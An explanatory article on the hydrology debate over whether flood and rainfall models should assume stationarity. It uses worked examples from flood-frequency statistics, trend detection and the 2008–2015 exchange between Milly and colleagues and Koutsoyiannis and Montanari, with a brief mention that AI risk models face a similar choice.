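# The "stationarity is immortal" rebuttal to nonstationary flood and rainfall models, and its bearing on AI risk models

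## Flood records, design floods and the meaning of stationarity

Stationarity is, roughly, the assumption that the odds of a flood of a given size stay the same from year to year, even though the floods themselves vary. Engineers make this assumption when they use past floods and rainfall to estimate future ones, and much of the world relies on it to design dams, bridges and storm drains and to draw flood maps. In 2008 a group of hydrologists and climate scientists argued in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead" because climate change had made the assumption untenable. Others answered that it was "immortal", and that the models meant to replace it could easily produce worse forecasts. The dispute is an example of a general problem in statistics. When conditions seem to be changing, a forecaster can either include the change in the model or leave it out and accept wider uncertainty.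 Some models of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem, because they make the rate or severity of harm depend on a capability index, a single number that summarises how capable an AI system is.

### From a river gauge to a design flood

Hydrologists usually estimate rare floods from an annual maximum series, which records the largest flow or the heaviest rainfall of each year at one site. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), written for US federal agencies, uses the Moose River at Victory, Vermont, as a worked example. The river there drains about 75 square miles of mostly forested land. Its series has 68 values, one for each year from 1947 to 2014, ranging from 1,160 cubic feet per second in 1959 to 4,940 in 1973. Keeping only one value a year loses some information, since a wet year may bring two large floods,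 but the loss matters little when estimating rare floods.

An engineer uses this series to estimate a design flood, the flood size that a structure must be able to withstand. A common choice is the flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year, known as the 100-year flood. The name is misleading. If the chance of exceedance is p each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% flood, that is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over a century.

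Most flood records are too short to estimate the 1% flood by counting past floods. A standard rule of thumb gives the largest of n annual floods a yearly exceedance chance of about 1/(n + 1). For the Moose River that is 1 in 69, and for a 30-year record it would be 1 in 31. Even a century of data has a 37% chance of containing no 1% flood. So hydrologists fit a probability distribution, a smooth curve that assigns a chance to every flood size, and use its upper tail to estimate rare floods.

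US agencies have used the log-Pearson Type III distribution for this since 1967. In the simplest case the fit takes four steps:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of every annual maximum.
2. Compute three numbers from the logarithms: their mean, their standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) and their skew (how lopsided they are).
3. Look up the factor K for that skew and the chosen probability, which fixes how many standard deviations above the mean the design flood lies.
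4. Add K standard deviations to the mean, and convert back from logarithms to flow.

For the Moose River, the mean is 3.3286, the standard deviation 0.1403 and the skew about 0.4. At a 1% chance, K is about 2.613 and the sum is 3.6952, which corresponds to a 100-year flood of 4,957 cubic feet per second, slightly above the largest flood on record. England and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at 4,131 to 7,735. Their estimate for the 500-year flood is 6,313, with an interval of 4,929 to 12,850. The upper limit is more than twice the lower one, even though 68 years is a fairly good record by the standards of the field.

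Many hydrologists prefer the generalised extreme value distribution, which has a theoretical pedigree: under broad conditions, the maximum of a large number of independent values tends towards this family of curves. The chance that a year's maximum stays below x is

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the heaviness of its upper tail. Setting F(x) to 0.99 and solving for x gives the 100-year flood. A common way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the μ, σ and ξ that would have made the observed record most probable. Either way the analyst estimates three parameters, and the one that governs the shape of the tail is the hardest to pin down from a few decades of data.

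All of this assumes that the floods of 1947 and 2014, and those of the next fifty years, are draws from the same distribution. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the distribution has changed.

### What stationarity means

A stochastic process is a mathematical model that treats a quantity changing in time as a family of random variables, one for each time. For annual floods there is one random variable for 1947, another for 1948, and so on, each with its own distribution and possibly depending on the others. The Soviet mathematicians Aleksandr Khinchin (Khintchine in the German journals of the time) and Andrey Kolmogorov gave the definition of a stationary process in the 1930s. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, write it as

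F(x(t₁), x(t₂), …, x(tₙ)) = F(x(t₁ + τ), x(t₂ + τ), …, x(tₙ + τ))

for every n, every choice of times t₁ to tₙ and every shift τ. Here F is the joint probability distribution, which gives the chances of all combinations of values at those times.

For n = 1, the equation requires every year's flood to have the same distribution, and hence the same mean, spread and 1% flood. For n = 2, it also requires the dependence between two years' floods to vary only with the gap between them, so the floods of 1950 and 1955 are related in the same way as those of 2050 and 2055. A stationary process can still vary widely, and its high values can cluster for decades, a behaviour known as long-term persistence.

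Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, described stationarity less formally as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". They took this to imply the n = 1 case, that a variable such as the annual flood peak has a probability distribution that does not change with time, and the further claim that hydrologists can estimate that distribution's properties from the instrument record.

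In a nonstationary model at least one statistical property, such as the mean, is a stated function of time or of some other changing quantity. The plainest version is the trend model, in which the mean follows a straight line:

mean in year t = a + bt

Random scatter around the line stays stationary. With a log-Pearson curve, the stationary model has three parameters (mean, standard deviation and skew), and the trend model has four because a and b replace the single mean. If b is zero, the two models are the same. Letting the standard deviation change as well would add a fifth parameter.

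The extra number, b, makes the design flood depend on the year. Suppose the mean logarithm at the Moose River were rising by 0.001 a year (an invented figure), with the spread and skew fixed. A 1% flood of 4,957 cubic feet per second in 2014 would become about 5,560 by 2064. An engineer would have to decide which year's flood to build for, and would be assuming that b stays constant for half a century beyond the data.

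A model's parameters can depend on a measured quantity other than time, such as the share of a river basin under concrete, or global temperature. Such a quantity is called a covariate. The mean becomes a + bc, where c is the covariate, so a forecast requires a future value of c as well as an estimate of b. The US weather and oceans agency has been moving towards such models. NOAA (2025) describes a pilot rainfall atlas for Montana that combines the generalised extreme value distribution with nonstationary techniques and includes global temperature among its inputs.

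Elsewhere in American practice, the stationary model remains the default, with growing qualifications. England and colleagues assumed that the flood distribution does not change with time and did not evaluate methods for handling a changing climate. They do allow time-varying parameters where the evidence is good enough to quantify the change. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE, 2026) requires an assessment of long-term change for every project whose analysis assumes stationarity.

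### One record out of many possible ones

A stochastic process describes all the histories a river might have had. The gauge recorded one of them, which statisticians call a realisation. So "the average flood" can mean two things.

If the Moose River's history could be run a thousand times, with the same climate and basin but different weather, the average of the thousand floods of 1973 would approximate the ensemble average for that year. The ensemble average is E[x(t)] = ∫ x f(x; t) dx, where f(x; t) is the probability density in year t. The figure of 3.3286 is a time average, taken along a single history from 1947 to 2014, and another run would have produced a different number. Stationarity concerns the ensemble, so a stationary process has the same ensemble average every year, even though its time average over any finite period varies by chance.

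Nobody can observe the ensemble, so hydrologists use the time average instead. This works if the process is ergodic, meaning that time averages converge to the ensemble average as the record grows. Stationarity alone does not guarantee ergodicity. If a single coin toss at the beginning of time had fixed the river's mean, the process would be stationary, but a record of any length would reflect only one of the two possible means.

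It is also impossible to tell from a record alone whether the process that produced it was stationary. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari illustrate this with artificial data in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015 conference slides). They draw a level at random from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, hold it for a random time that averages 50 steps, add a little noise, then draw again. No step depends on the date, so the process is stationary. Yet the first 50 values hover around 1.8, and by the hundredth the series has jumped to about 3.5, so most people would say that something had changed. Over 1,000 values, the jump is one of many. The example is extreme, since a level of at least 3.5 is three or more standard deviations above the mean and should turn up about once in 740 draws, but the same ambiguity is common enough in real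 rivers. The review *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) warns that a shift lasting some 30 years may be a temporary excursion within a longer record, or a product of the start and end dates that the analyst chose.

### Bias, variance and overfitting

If the record cannot settle the matter, it may seem prudent to include a trend just in case. A small invented example shows what that costs. Take a river whose annual maximum has a true mean of 100 cubic metres per second and no trend, with independent scatter from year to year (standard deviation 15). Five years of measurements give 80, 110, 90, 120 and 100. Three curves of increasing flexibility fit them as follows:

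| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared misses, years 1–5 | Forecast for year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mean | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Straight line | 2 | 750 | 115 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | −270 |

Each added parameter improves the fit to the past data but here makes the forecast worse. The polynomial passes exactly through all five points and then predicts a negative flow. It overfits, meaning that it matches chance variation in one sample that will not recur. The straight line also overfits, but less severely. It rises by 5 a year when there is no real trend, and by year 15 it would put the mean at 160.

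Variance is the scatter of an estimate from one sample to another. Over many five-year records from this river, the flat mean would scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of about 7, and the line's forecast for year 15 would scatter with a standard deviation of about 57. Bias is the systematic error that remains after averaging over all those samples. Neither method is biased on this river, which has no trend.

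If the river's mean really does rise by 5 a year, the flat mean is too low by an average of 60 in year 15, because it describes the middle of the record. The line has no bias, but its forecasts vary as widely as before. A forecast's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, which comes to 3,645 for the flat mean and 3,285 for the line. The correct model is therefore only slightly more accurate, even though the trend raises the mean by more than half within a decade of the last measurement. Five years is a very short record, and a longer one would favour the line much more.

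### The exchange, 2008–2015

In a handful of papers, researchers debated which error matters more for floods. Several of them knew each other's work well. Cohn, who co-wrote the federal guidelines, and Milly were both at the US Geological Survey.

- **1 February 2008.** Milly and colleagues published *Stationarity is dead: Whither water management?* in *Science*.
- **2011.** Two papers appeared back to back in the *Journal of the American Water Resources Association*: *Stationarity: Wanted dead or alive?*, by Lins and Cohn (2011), and *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, by Koutsoyiannis (2011), of the National Technical University of Athens.
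- **2012.** Matalas (2012) published *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* in the *Journal of Water Resources Planning and Management*.
- **2014.** Montanari and Koutsoyiannis published *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity is Immortal!* in *Water Resources Research*. Montanari is at the University of Bologna.
- **2015.** *Negligent killing of scientific concepts: the stationarity case*, by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), came out in print in the *Hydrological Sciences Journal*, having been online since 2014. Serinaldi and Kilsby published *Stationarity is undead* in *Advances in Water Resources*. In September the original authors, with two additional colleagues, replied to their critics in *Water Resources Research*: Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*.

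## The case that stationarity is dead

Milly and colleagues wrote their 2008 article to persuade the people who plan dams, levees and reservoirs to stop using stationarity as the default assumption. They did not claim that the assumption had ever been exactly true. Dams, drainage works and new land uses had long been changing river flows, and engineers knew how to adjust for them. The climate also drifts naturally, but planners had generally treated that drift as too small to matter. Milly and colleagues thought human-caused warming was too large and too widespread to ignore.

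### From warming to a changing distribution

Their argument starts from physics rather than any one river's record. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the atmosphere carries more moisture as it warms. Where winds bring that moisture together, precipitation increases, and flood risk may increase too. Shrinking snowpacks and glaciers store less water from one season to the next. Wind patterns also shift, and the subtropical dry zone appeared to be expanding towards the poles, which reduces river flow in the regions it reaches.

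Water structures last for decades, and in 2008 the world was spending more than $500 billion a year on them. Milly and colleagues expected warming to continue even if countries cut emissions sharply, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time and the oceans warm slowly. A change too small to notice when a dam opens could therefore be large before the dam is retired.

They granted that waiting had been sensible. River flows had not clearly left their natural range, engineers' allowance for short records also covered small changes in climate, and climate projections had little credibility. *Global pattern of trends in streamflow and water availability* (Milly, Dunne and Vecchia, 2005) helped persuade them to stop waiting. It found that an ensemble of 12 climate models had statistically significant skill in reproducing the regional pattern of twentieth-century changes in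 streamflow. In the same models, runoff rises by 10–40% by 2050 in places such as eastern equatorial Africa and the La Plata basin in South America, and falls by 10–30% in others, including southern Europe and the Middle East.

Those figures are for average flow. *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008) had less evidence on floods. It described attempts to detect a change in global flood frequency as equivocal, and cited studies of ancient floods, which suggest that small changes in average climate can produce large changes in extremes. The evidence has since improved. *Globally observed trends in mean and extreme river flow* (Gudmundsson, Boulange and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from 7,250 gauges for 1971 to 2010. The trends in low, average and high flows matched model simulations only when the simulations included human-caused climate change. Changes in water and land management alone did not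 reproduce the pattern. This is good evidence that warming has already altered rivers at the global scale, but it does not show how much the 1% flood has changed at a particular bridge, or whether warming is a usable predictor there.

The remaining premise is that the change has no precedent. An engineer predicting how a new suburb will affect a stream can study other streams whose basins have already filled with houses, and can check the method against their records. In their 2015 reply to critics, Milly and colleagues pointed out that nobody can do this for greenhouse warming, because there is no second Earth to compare. Researchers also haven't found such a rapid change in greenhouse gases in the evidence of past climates. The lack of precedent is a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on the old flow record, and equally whatever replaces them, since nobody can test the replacement on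 a comparable case. Milly and colleagues accept that hydrologists have no "tried and true" tools for this, but they concluded that a probability model of annual flow generally has to allow the distribution to change.

### A stationary part in a nonstationary whole

The 2015 reply puts the idea into a formula:

Z = a + bz

Z is the quantity that matters to the planner, such as annual flow, and z is a random series. The functions a(t) and b(t) are deterministic, meaning that a rule sets their values at each date without any chance. The trend model described earlier, in which a and b were fixed numbers, is the special case where a(t) follows a straight line and b(t) stays constant. Human influence on the climate might determine a(t) and b(t), while z comes from chaotic behaviour in the climate system and from unpredictable natural events such as volcanic eruptions.

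Suppose z is stationary, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In year t, Z has mean a(t) and standard deviation b(t), so Z is stationary only if a and b are constant. For example, suppose a river's annual maximum flow has a mean of 100 cubic metres per second and a standard deviation of 15. If z follows a normal curve, the 1% flood is 134.9 cubic metres per second.

| Mean, a | Standard deviation, b | Yearly chance of exceeding 134.9 |
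|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 1.0% |
| 110 | 15 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 18 | 2.6% |
| 110 | 18 | 8.3% |

The distribution of z is the same in every row. But if the mean rose by 10% and the spread by 20%, a levee built for the 1% flood would have an 8.3% chance of being overtopped each year.

This answers Matalas, who had written in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* that stationarity is almost always part of the composition of a time series, so it was premature to declare it dead. Milly and colleagues agree about z, and they also accept the view of Montanari and Koutsoyiannis that every hydrological model needs a stationary random component. They had declared only the stationarity of Z dead. They regard the rest as semantics, although their critics think the definitions matter much more than that.

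An analyst who knows a and b can recover z by computing (Z − a)/b, then apply the usual statistical tools for stationary series. But a and b are hard to know. For future flows, Milly and colleagues suggest adding a stationary component, which describes the river as it would behave without human-caused climate change, to a climate component made up of a model projection and a random term for the projection's error. Predictions from a nonstationary model of this kind can be very uncertain, and Milly and colleagues think they should be.

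Milly and colleagues also argued that their critics had already accepted some nonstationarity. Lins and Cohn had suggested that planners might want to recognise the extra uncertainty that human influence on the climate introduces, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had recommended stationarity with "larger uncertainty". Milly and colleagues reasoned that if uncertainty is larger in future than it was in the past, the spread of the distribution changes with time, so the process is nonstationary by definition. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018) rejected this reading in *Untenable nonstationarity*. They replied that long-term persistence makes the spread larger than it would be for independent years, but does so in every period, so the distribution need not change with time. That seems right about persistence, but it does not answer the point about Lins and Cohn, who were writing about uncertainty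 that human influence adds.

### The cost of missing a trend

Long flood records often don't show the changes one might expect if warming is altering rivers. In *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States*, Villarini, Serinaldi and colleagues (2009) examined 50 stations with at least a century of data. Land use had changed significantly in every basin, and many basins had acquired reservoirs. They still concluded that it was "easier to proclaim the demise of stationarity" than to prove it from the flood peaks.

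Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, explain why it would be a mistake to keep assuming stationarity just because a test finds no significant trend. The usual test starts from the hypothesis that there is no trend, and the analyst rejects it only if the record would be surprising without one. By convention, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no trend exists, but the convention doesn't limit the chance of missing a real trend. After a false alarm, a society spends money on flood defences it did not need, whereas a missed trend leaves it unprepared for damaging floods. Vogel and colleagues consider the missed trend often much the worse error, yet every trend study they had reviewed took "no trend" as its starting hypothesis.

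They also give an approximate formula for the chance β of missing a trend. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate it is

β = P(T ≤ t₀.₉₅ − δ√n), with δ = ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of years in the record and ρ is the correlation between flow (or its logarithm) and time. T follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a bell curve slightly wider than the normal curve, and t₀.₉₅ is the 95th percentile of that distribution. A long record or a strong correlation makes β small.

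The Moose River can serve as an example. Take the invented trend used earlier, a rise of 0.001 a year in the mean logarithm of the annual maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.1403 around the line. Within 50 years that trend would double the yearly chance of a flood of 4,957 cubic feet per second, from 1% to about 2%. The formula gives these chances of missing it:

| Length of record | Chance of missing the trend |
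|---|---|
| 30 years | 91% |
| 68 years (the actual record) | 70% |
| 100 years | 35% |
| 114 years | 20% |

The river's record began in 1947, so it won't reach 114 years until 2060, when the chance of the 4,957 flood would already have nearly doubled. The analyst could instead accept a false-alarm rate of 20% rather than 5%, which would cut the chance of a miss with the 68-year record from 70% to 38%. All these figures assume that one year's flood is independent of the next. Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that persistence makes real trends harder to tell from chance, and they warn that projections of past trends should include prediction intervals that widen with uncertainty about the data and the model.

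One of their proposals, taken from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, is to reverse the starting hypothesis and assume a trend until the record contradicts it. This shifts the burden of proof but adds no information. If the Moose River had no trend, an analyst who started by assuming a rise of at least 0.001 a year would fail to reject that assumption about 70% of the time. The record is too short to settle whether a trend of this size exists, whichever hypothesis the analyst starts with.

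Treating the matter as a decision may be more useful. *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, 2014) combines the results of a trend test with the cost of the defences and the damage they would avoid, and compares the options by expected regret. Regret is the extra cost of a choice over the best choice in hindsight. As an invented example, suppose that raising a levee costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of damage if a trend exists, but none if it does not. The regret is $10 million for building without a trend and $30 million for failing to build with one. If p is the probability of a trend, building has the lower expected regret when 30p exceeds 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above 25%. Building can therefore be the better choice even when a trend probably does not exist.

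Everything then depends on p, which a trend test does not provide. The β in the tables is the chance of missing a trend of a stated size if one exists, not the chance that one exists. For Milly and colleagues, thermodynamics gives reason to expect a growing change in the water cycle, so a planner should take the risk of missing it seriously even while natural variability hides it. Without such an outside reason, the missed-trend argument would apply equally to falling floods or any other change too small to detect.

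Serinaldi and colleagues, severe critics of trend tests, agree that failing to reject "no trend" does not show that there is none. They object that the chance of detecting a trend has no meaning until someone specifies how large the trend is, and that hydrologists commonly test for "some trend" without doing so. The calculation for the Moose River avoids this problem only because it starts with a stated size. For a real river, hydrologists would need a basis for choosing that size.

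### What Milly and colleagues concede

The 2015 reply is more cautious than the slogan that prompted it. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had objected that a nonstationary model's extra parameters increase its estimation variance. Milly and colleagues agree, but ask whether planners should ignore the uncertainty that climate change introduces just because it is hard to quantify. The question is fair, but the extra variance remains. Even where a river's flow distribution is changing, a model that estimates the change can forecast worse than one that leaves it out.

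Milly and colleagues also call climate models and their links to hydrological models "uncertain and insufficiently tested". Because the models disagree widely, share biases and represent small-scale processes imperfectly, Milly and colleagues treat each projection as a sample of a possible future that depends on an assumed path of greenhouse gases. A planner can assign probabilities to the paths and to the models' errors, or can do without probabilities and look for designs that would survive extreme but possible cases. Milly and colleagues argue against requiring projections to be reliable before anyone uses them, because no model is perfectly reliable even for the effects of urbanisation.

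They also say that estimates of the trend should draw on climate theory, models and expert opinion as well as data, and that they never suggested identifying a nonstationary model from historical observations alone. A straight line fitted to one gauge's flow record and extended is the easiest kind of nonstationary model to criticise, but they don't defend that kind. They share the worry that abandoning accepted methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failures.

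In 2008 they called for a successor to stationarity and outlined how hydrologists might build one by combining flow records and evidence of ancient floods with projections from several climate models under several emissions paths. In 2015 they wrote that they did not claim anyone had found it. Spence and Brown (2016), in *Nonstationary decision model for flood risk decision scaling*, also described the successor methods as not yet established. A planner who accepted the whole argument in 2015 would have known that a and b were probably changing but had no agreed way to estimate them.

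## The case that stationarity is immortal

The main argument against nonstationary models is older than the slogan it came to answer. Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *Nonstationarity versus scaling in hydrology*, objected to the common practice of treating long-term trends in flow records as "deterministic", and called it contradictory in both its reasoning and its terminology. The 2014 and 2015 papers with Montanari turned this objection into a general account of when a hydrologist may use a nonstationary model. The 2014 paper lists four numbered conclusions for engineering design. Combined with the 2015 paper, they give an argument in five steps:

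1. Stationarity and nonstationarity are properties of mathematical models, not of rivers or climates.
2. Change is not the same thing as nonstationarity, because a stationary process changes too.
3. A nonstationary model needs a deterministic function of time, which the modeller must reach by deduction and check against data not used to build the model.
4. Whatever that function explains, a random part remains, and the modeller has to treat it as stationary.
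5. Where nobody can credibly predict the change, a stationary model with wider uncertainty is the better choice.

On this view, stationarity cannot die because every forecast relies on it somewhere. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis call it a "modeling convenience" and add that modeling concepts die only when they become useless.

### Models and rivers

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari explain the first step by reversing Plato's view that the ideal forms were real and the physical world was their shadow. In modern science, the physical world is real and always changing, and models are its imperfect copies. Probability distributions belong to the models, so a river itself is neither stationary nor nonstationary. They suspected that most papers with phrases such as "nonstationary data" had missed this, and Google Scholar listed 14,700 papers with that phrase in March 2014. In *A Comment on Stationarity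 and Nonstationarity*, Koutsoyiannis (2012) compared killing an abstract concept to killing a ghost. He also wrote that, without the drama, the message of the *Science* article was that things change, which Heraclitus had already said.

They are right about the definition, and Milly and colleagues used the same one in their 2015 reply. But less follows from it than the tone suggests. Straightness is a geometric concept, but a surveyor can say that a road isn't straight, meaning that a straight line describes it badly. Similarly, "this river is nonstationary" can mean that a model with a fixed distribution describes its floods badly, or will predict them badly, which is a claim about the world that may be true or false.

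The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather and climate agency, issued a statement on the terminology. It began as a note by Lins, which the agency's Commission for Hydrology discussed in November 2012. The commission recommended peer review before publication, according to WMO's *Abridged final report with resolutions and recommendations* (2012), and WMO's *First Circular Letter* (2014) reports that the reviewers had finished and the statement had been published. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari wrote that their paper had exactly the same purpose. The statement is hardly independent, though, since Lins had co-written *Stationarity: Wanted dead or alive?* and was the commission's president by the time of the 2014 letter.

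By Koutsoyiannis's account, the note was about evidence as well as terminology. Lins accepted nonstationary models for effects such as urbanisation, but pointed out that flood records from undeveloped basins showed clusters of upward and downward trends, with no consistent trend that anyone could confidently attribute to the climate. This is evidence against a uniform rise in floods, but weaker evidence against an effect of warming, because climate models also simulate rising flows in some regions and falling flows in others.

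### Change inside a stationary model

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis support the distinction between change and nonstationarity with a short calculation. White noise is a series of independent draws from one distribution. Take normal white noise with standard deviation σ_X, and let its mean be random as well, drawn afresh each year from a normal distribution with mean μ_Z and standard deviation σ_Z. The result is again normal white noise, with

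mean = μ_Z and standard deviation = √(σ_X² + σ_Z²)

Neither quantity depends on the year, so the process is stationary even though its mean was supposed to change all the time. The variation in the mean adds to the total spread. In the earlier example, the river's annual maximum has a mean of 100 cubic metres per second and a standard deviation of 15. If the mean itself varies with a standard deviation of 8, the total standard deviation is 17, and the 1% flood rises from 134.9 to 139.5 cubic metres per second.

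The example is a little too easy, because a mean drawn afresh every year has no persistence or direction, unlike the climate changes that worry people. The artificial series of shifting levels described earlier comes closer, because each level lasts 50 steps on average. In Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's version, a forecaster at step 150 has seen a large rise at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. Common practice would be to fit separate statistics to the three periods. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari consider this useless for prediction, and it does leave the forecaster with no idea when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

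Koutsoyiannis had calculated the difference in 2011. If the forecaster treats the sequence of levels as known, only the noise around them is unexplained, and its variance is 0.04. If the levels are random, the entire variance of the series is unexplained, and in the 1,000 values shown that is 0.38, almost ten times as much. (The generator's long-run variance is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, but 1,000 values contain only about 20 levels, so a sample's variance can easily differ from it by that much.) A forecaster who explains the past by its shifts in level and then uses the small leftover variance to predict the future will be badly overconfident.

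Koutsoyiannis's series is stationary because he built it that way. Serinaldi and colleagues made a fairer comparison with two artificial rivers, each with flows for 1916 to 2015 and an apparent shift around 1974–75. They made one by adding a real step to independent noise, and the other by cutting a century out of a 2,000-year series from a stationary process with long-term persistence. Tests for an abrupt change, including versions that allow for persistence, found a significant change in both. A visible step could therefore come from either kind of process, and showing that a stationary process could produce it does not establish that one did.

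### Forecasts that vary under a fixed model

A stationary model has the same mean every year, but it doesn't have to give the same forecast every year. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari distinguish the mean of the process from its mean given the observations so far:

E[x(t) | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ] = h(t)

Here h(t) can vary with time even though E[x(t)] does not. Forecasters use what they call conditioning, with the recent local average and a reduced variance for the near future, and the overall average and the full variance for the distant future.

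The series of shifting levels shows how this works. Suppose the current level is known to be 3.5, far above the long-run mean of 2. Because the durations are exponentially distributed, the chance that the level survives another k steps is e^(−k/50), however long it has already lasted. If it ends, a new level comes from the original distribution. The expected value k steps ahead is then

2 + 1.5e^(−k/50)

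| Steps ahead | Expected value | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.30 | 49% |
| 10 | 3.23 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 50 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 19% |
| 200 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 1.2% |
| Very distant | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.3% |

The forecast changes over time even though the generator does not, because the current level is less useful for predicting later steps. An engineer who ignored the recent past would put the chance of exceeding 3.5 in the next step at 0.3%, when it is about 50%. So a stationary model can produce a design value that depends on the year, which many people would take as a sign that the model is nonstationary.

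In the table, the spread peaks at about 40 steps, when the forecaster is most unsure whether the unusual level has ended, and then shrinks. In their 2015 paper, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari describe the conditional variance as never decreasing with time, which is true of normally distributed processes but not of this one.

A larger difficulty is that the forecaster has to know the long-run mean of 2, towards which every forecast in the table returns, as well as the spread of the levels and how long they usually last. If levels lasted 50 years, a 68-year flood record would contain one or two of them. And if warming is moving the long-run mean, the river will not return to the old one. Matalas allowed in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* that the stationarity of the past may never recur, and that a future stationary state could have a different average. But a forecaster who conditions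 on the old average cannot anticipate the new one.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari propose deciding whether to call a process nonstationary by asking whether the change can be predicted deterministically. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis go further, writing that unpredictable or unknown changes in a process's statistics lead to a stationary approach.

A random walk is a counterexample. Suppose the river's mean starts at 100 and shifts permanently each year by an independent random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each shift adds 1 to the variance of the annual flood, which is 225 + t after t years. The ensemble average stays at 100, but the standard deviation grows from 15 to 17 after 64 years and 20 after 175. Nobody can predict whether the mean will go up or down, but the distribution depends on the year, so the process is nonstationary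 by the definition that both sides accept.

*On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools* (Koutsoyiannis, 2008), a conference poster from two months after the *Science* article, lists the random walk as nonstationary because its variance grows while its mean stays constant. Strictly speaking, the random walk also meets the requirement for a deterministic function of time, since its variance, 225 + t, is one. But that requirement does not imply that the change must be predictable.

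The argument uses "deterministic" in two senses. In the definition, it means only that a statistic such as the mean is not itself a random variable. In the practical rule, it means that somebody knows the function and can calculate its future values. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari merge the two when they describe a changing ensemble mean as "precisely known and perfectly predictable". But the mean of a stationary process is fixed, and no hydrologist knows it exactly. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis describe such statistics as "typically unknown constants". By the same reasoning, a model may contain an unknown function of time. Estimating that function may be much harder, perhaps hopeless with a short record, but that is a statistical problem that the definition does not settle.

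In the poster, Koutsoyiannis had an answer to the random walk, which is that unlimited accumulation happens only in mathematics. A real reservoir loses water to evaporation, leaks and spills, so its storage Y follows

Yᵢ = aYᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ, with 0 < a < 1

where X is the inflow. With a = 0.95 and an average inflow of 4, storage settles around 4/(1 − 0.95) = 80, and from then on the process is stationary.

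How long the process takes to settle depends on a. The effect of a disturbance halves in about 14 steps when a is 0.95, but takes almost 700 when a is 0.999. Over a 50-year design life, a process with a = 0.999 and independent inputs accumulates 47.6 times the variance of a single step, compared with 50 times for a true random walk. An engineer could not tell the two apart, and knowing that the process eventually becomes stationary would not help. Matalas doubted that a trend could continue well into the future without catastrophic consequences. That may be true, but a trend can also last for the life of a dam and then stop.

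The remaining demand is for deduction. On the poster, Koutsoyiannis defined a deterministic function as one that can be deduced independently of the data, so a line fitted to a flow record doesn't count. The 2011 paper's requirements are a causal relationship, a quantitative model of the change, and assurance that the model will apply in future. These are sensible, but in a postscript to the 2014 paper, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis write that all models of complex hydrological systems are necessarily inductive, because they rely on fitting to data. Taken literally, the demand for pure deduction would rule out every nonstationary flood model, including the urbanisation models they accept.

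Serinaldi and colleagues propose a more workable version. The modeller must either deduce the general form of the change or state it openly as a working hypothesis, and then estimate the numbers from data. For example, the Earth's motion explains why rivers have a yearly cycle, and the strength of the cycle can be estimated from each river's record. By this standard, the question about warming is whether physics determines the form of the change in floods well enough to be useful. Koutsoyiannis thought it did not, and argued in 2011 that climate models could not even reproduce the statistics of the past climate. The streamflow comparison that Milly and colleagues published in 2005 is evidence against his view, but only for average flow. In either case, the requirement to validate a model on data not used to fit it is sound, and stationary forecasts should meet it too.

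### Whether nonstationary data can teach anything

The boldest claim in the 2015 paper is that assuming nonstationarity "forbids inference from data". Koutsoyiannis and Montanari reason that such inference depends on ergodicity, the convergence of time averages to ensemble averages, and that a nonstationary process cannot be ergodic. If this were right, no flow record could inform a nonstationary model.

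Ordinary regression shows that it is too strong. Suppose the annual flood is a + bt plus stationary scatter with standard deviation σ, independent from year to year. The time average of the floods does not estimate any one year's mean. But the least-squares estimate of the slope b has variance

12σ² / [n(n² − 1)]

which shrinks towards zero as the number of years n grows. With σ = 15, the standard error of the slope is 0.32 cubic metres per second per year after 30 years of data, 0.09 after 68 and 0.05 after 100. The raw series isn't ergodic, but the scatter around the line is, and that is enough.

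Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had given the reason a year earlier, when they argued that every well-fitted nonstationary model leaves stationary residuals. They meant this as evidence that stationarity is indispensable, and it is, but it also means that a modeller can learn from nonstationary data. A random walk is harder to learn from. According to teaching notes from the University of Warwick, neither standard distribution theory nor the law that sample averages settle on the true mean holds for such series. The usual remedy, which Matalas mentions, is to analyse the differences between successive values, because those differences are stationary.

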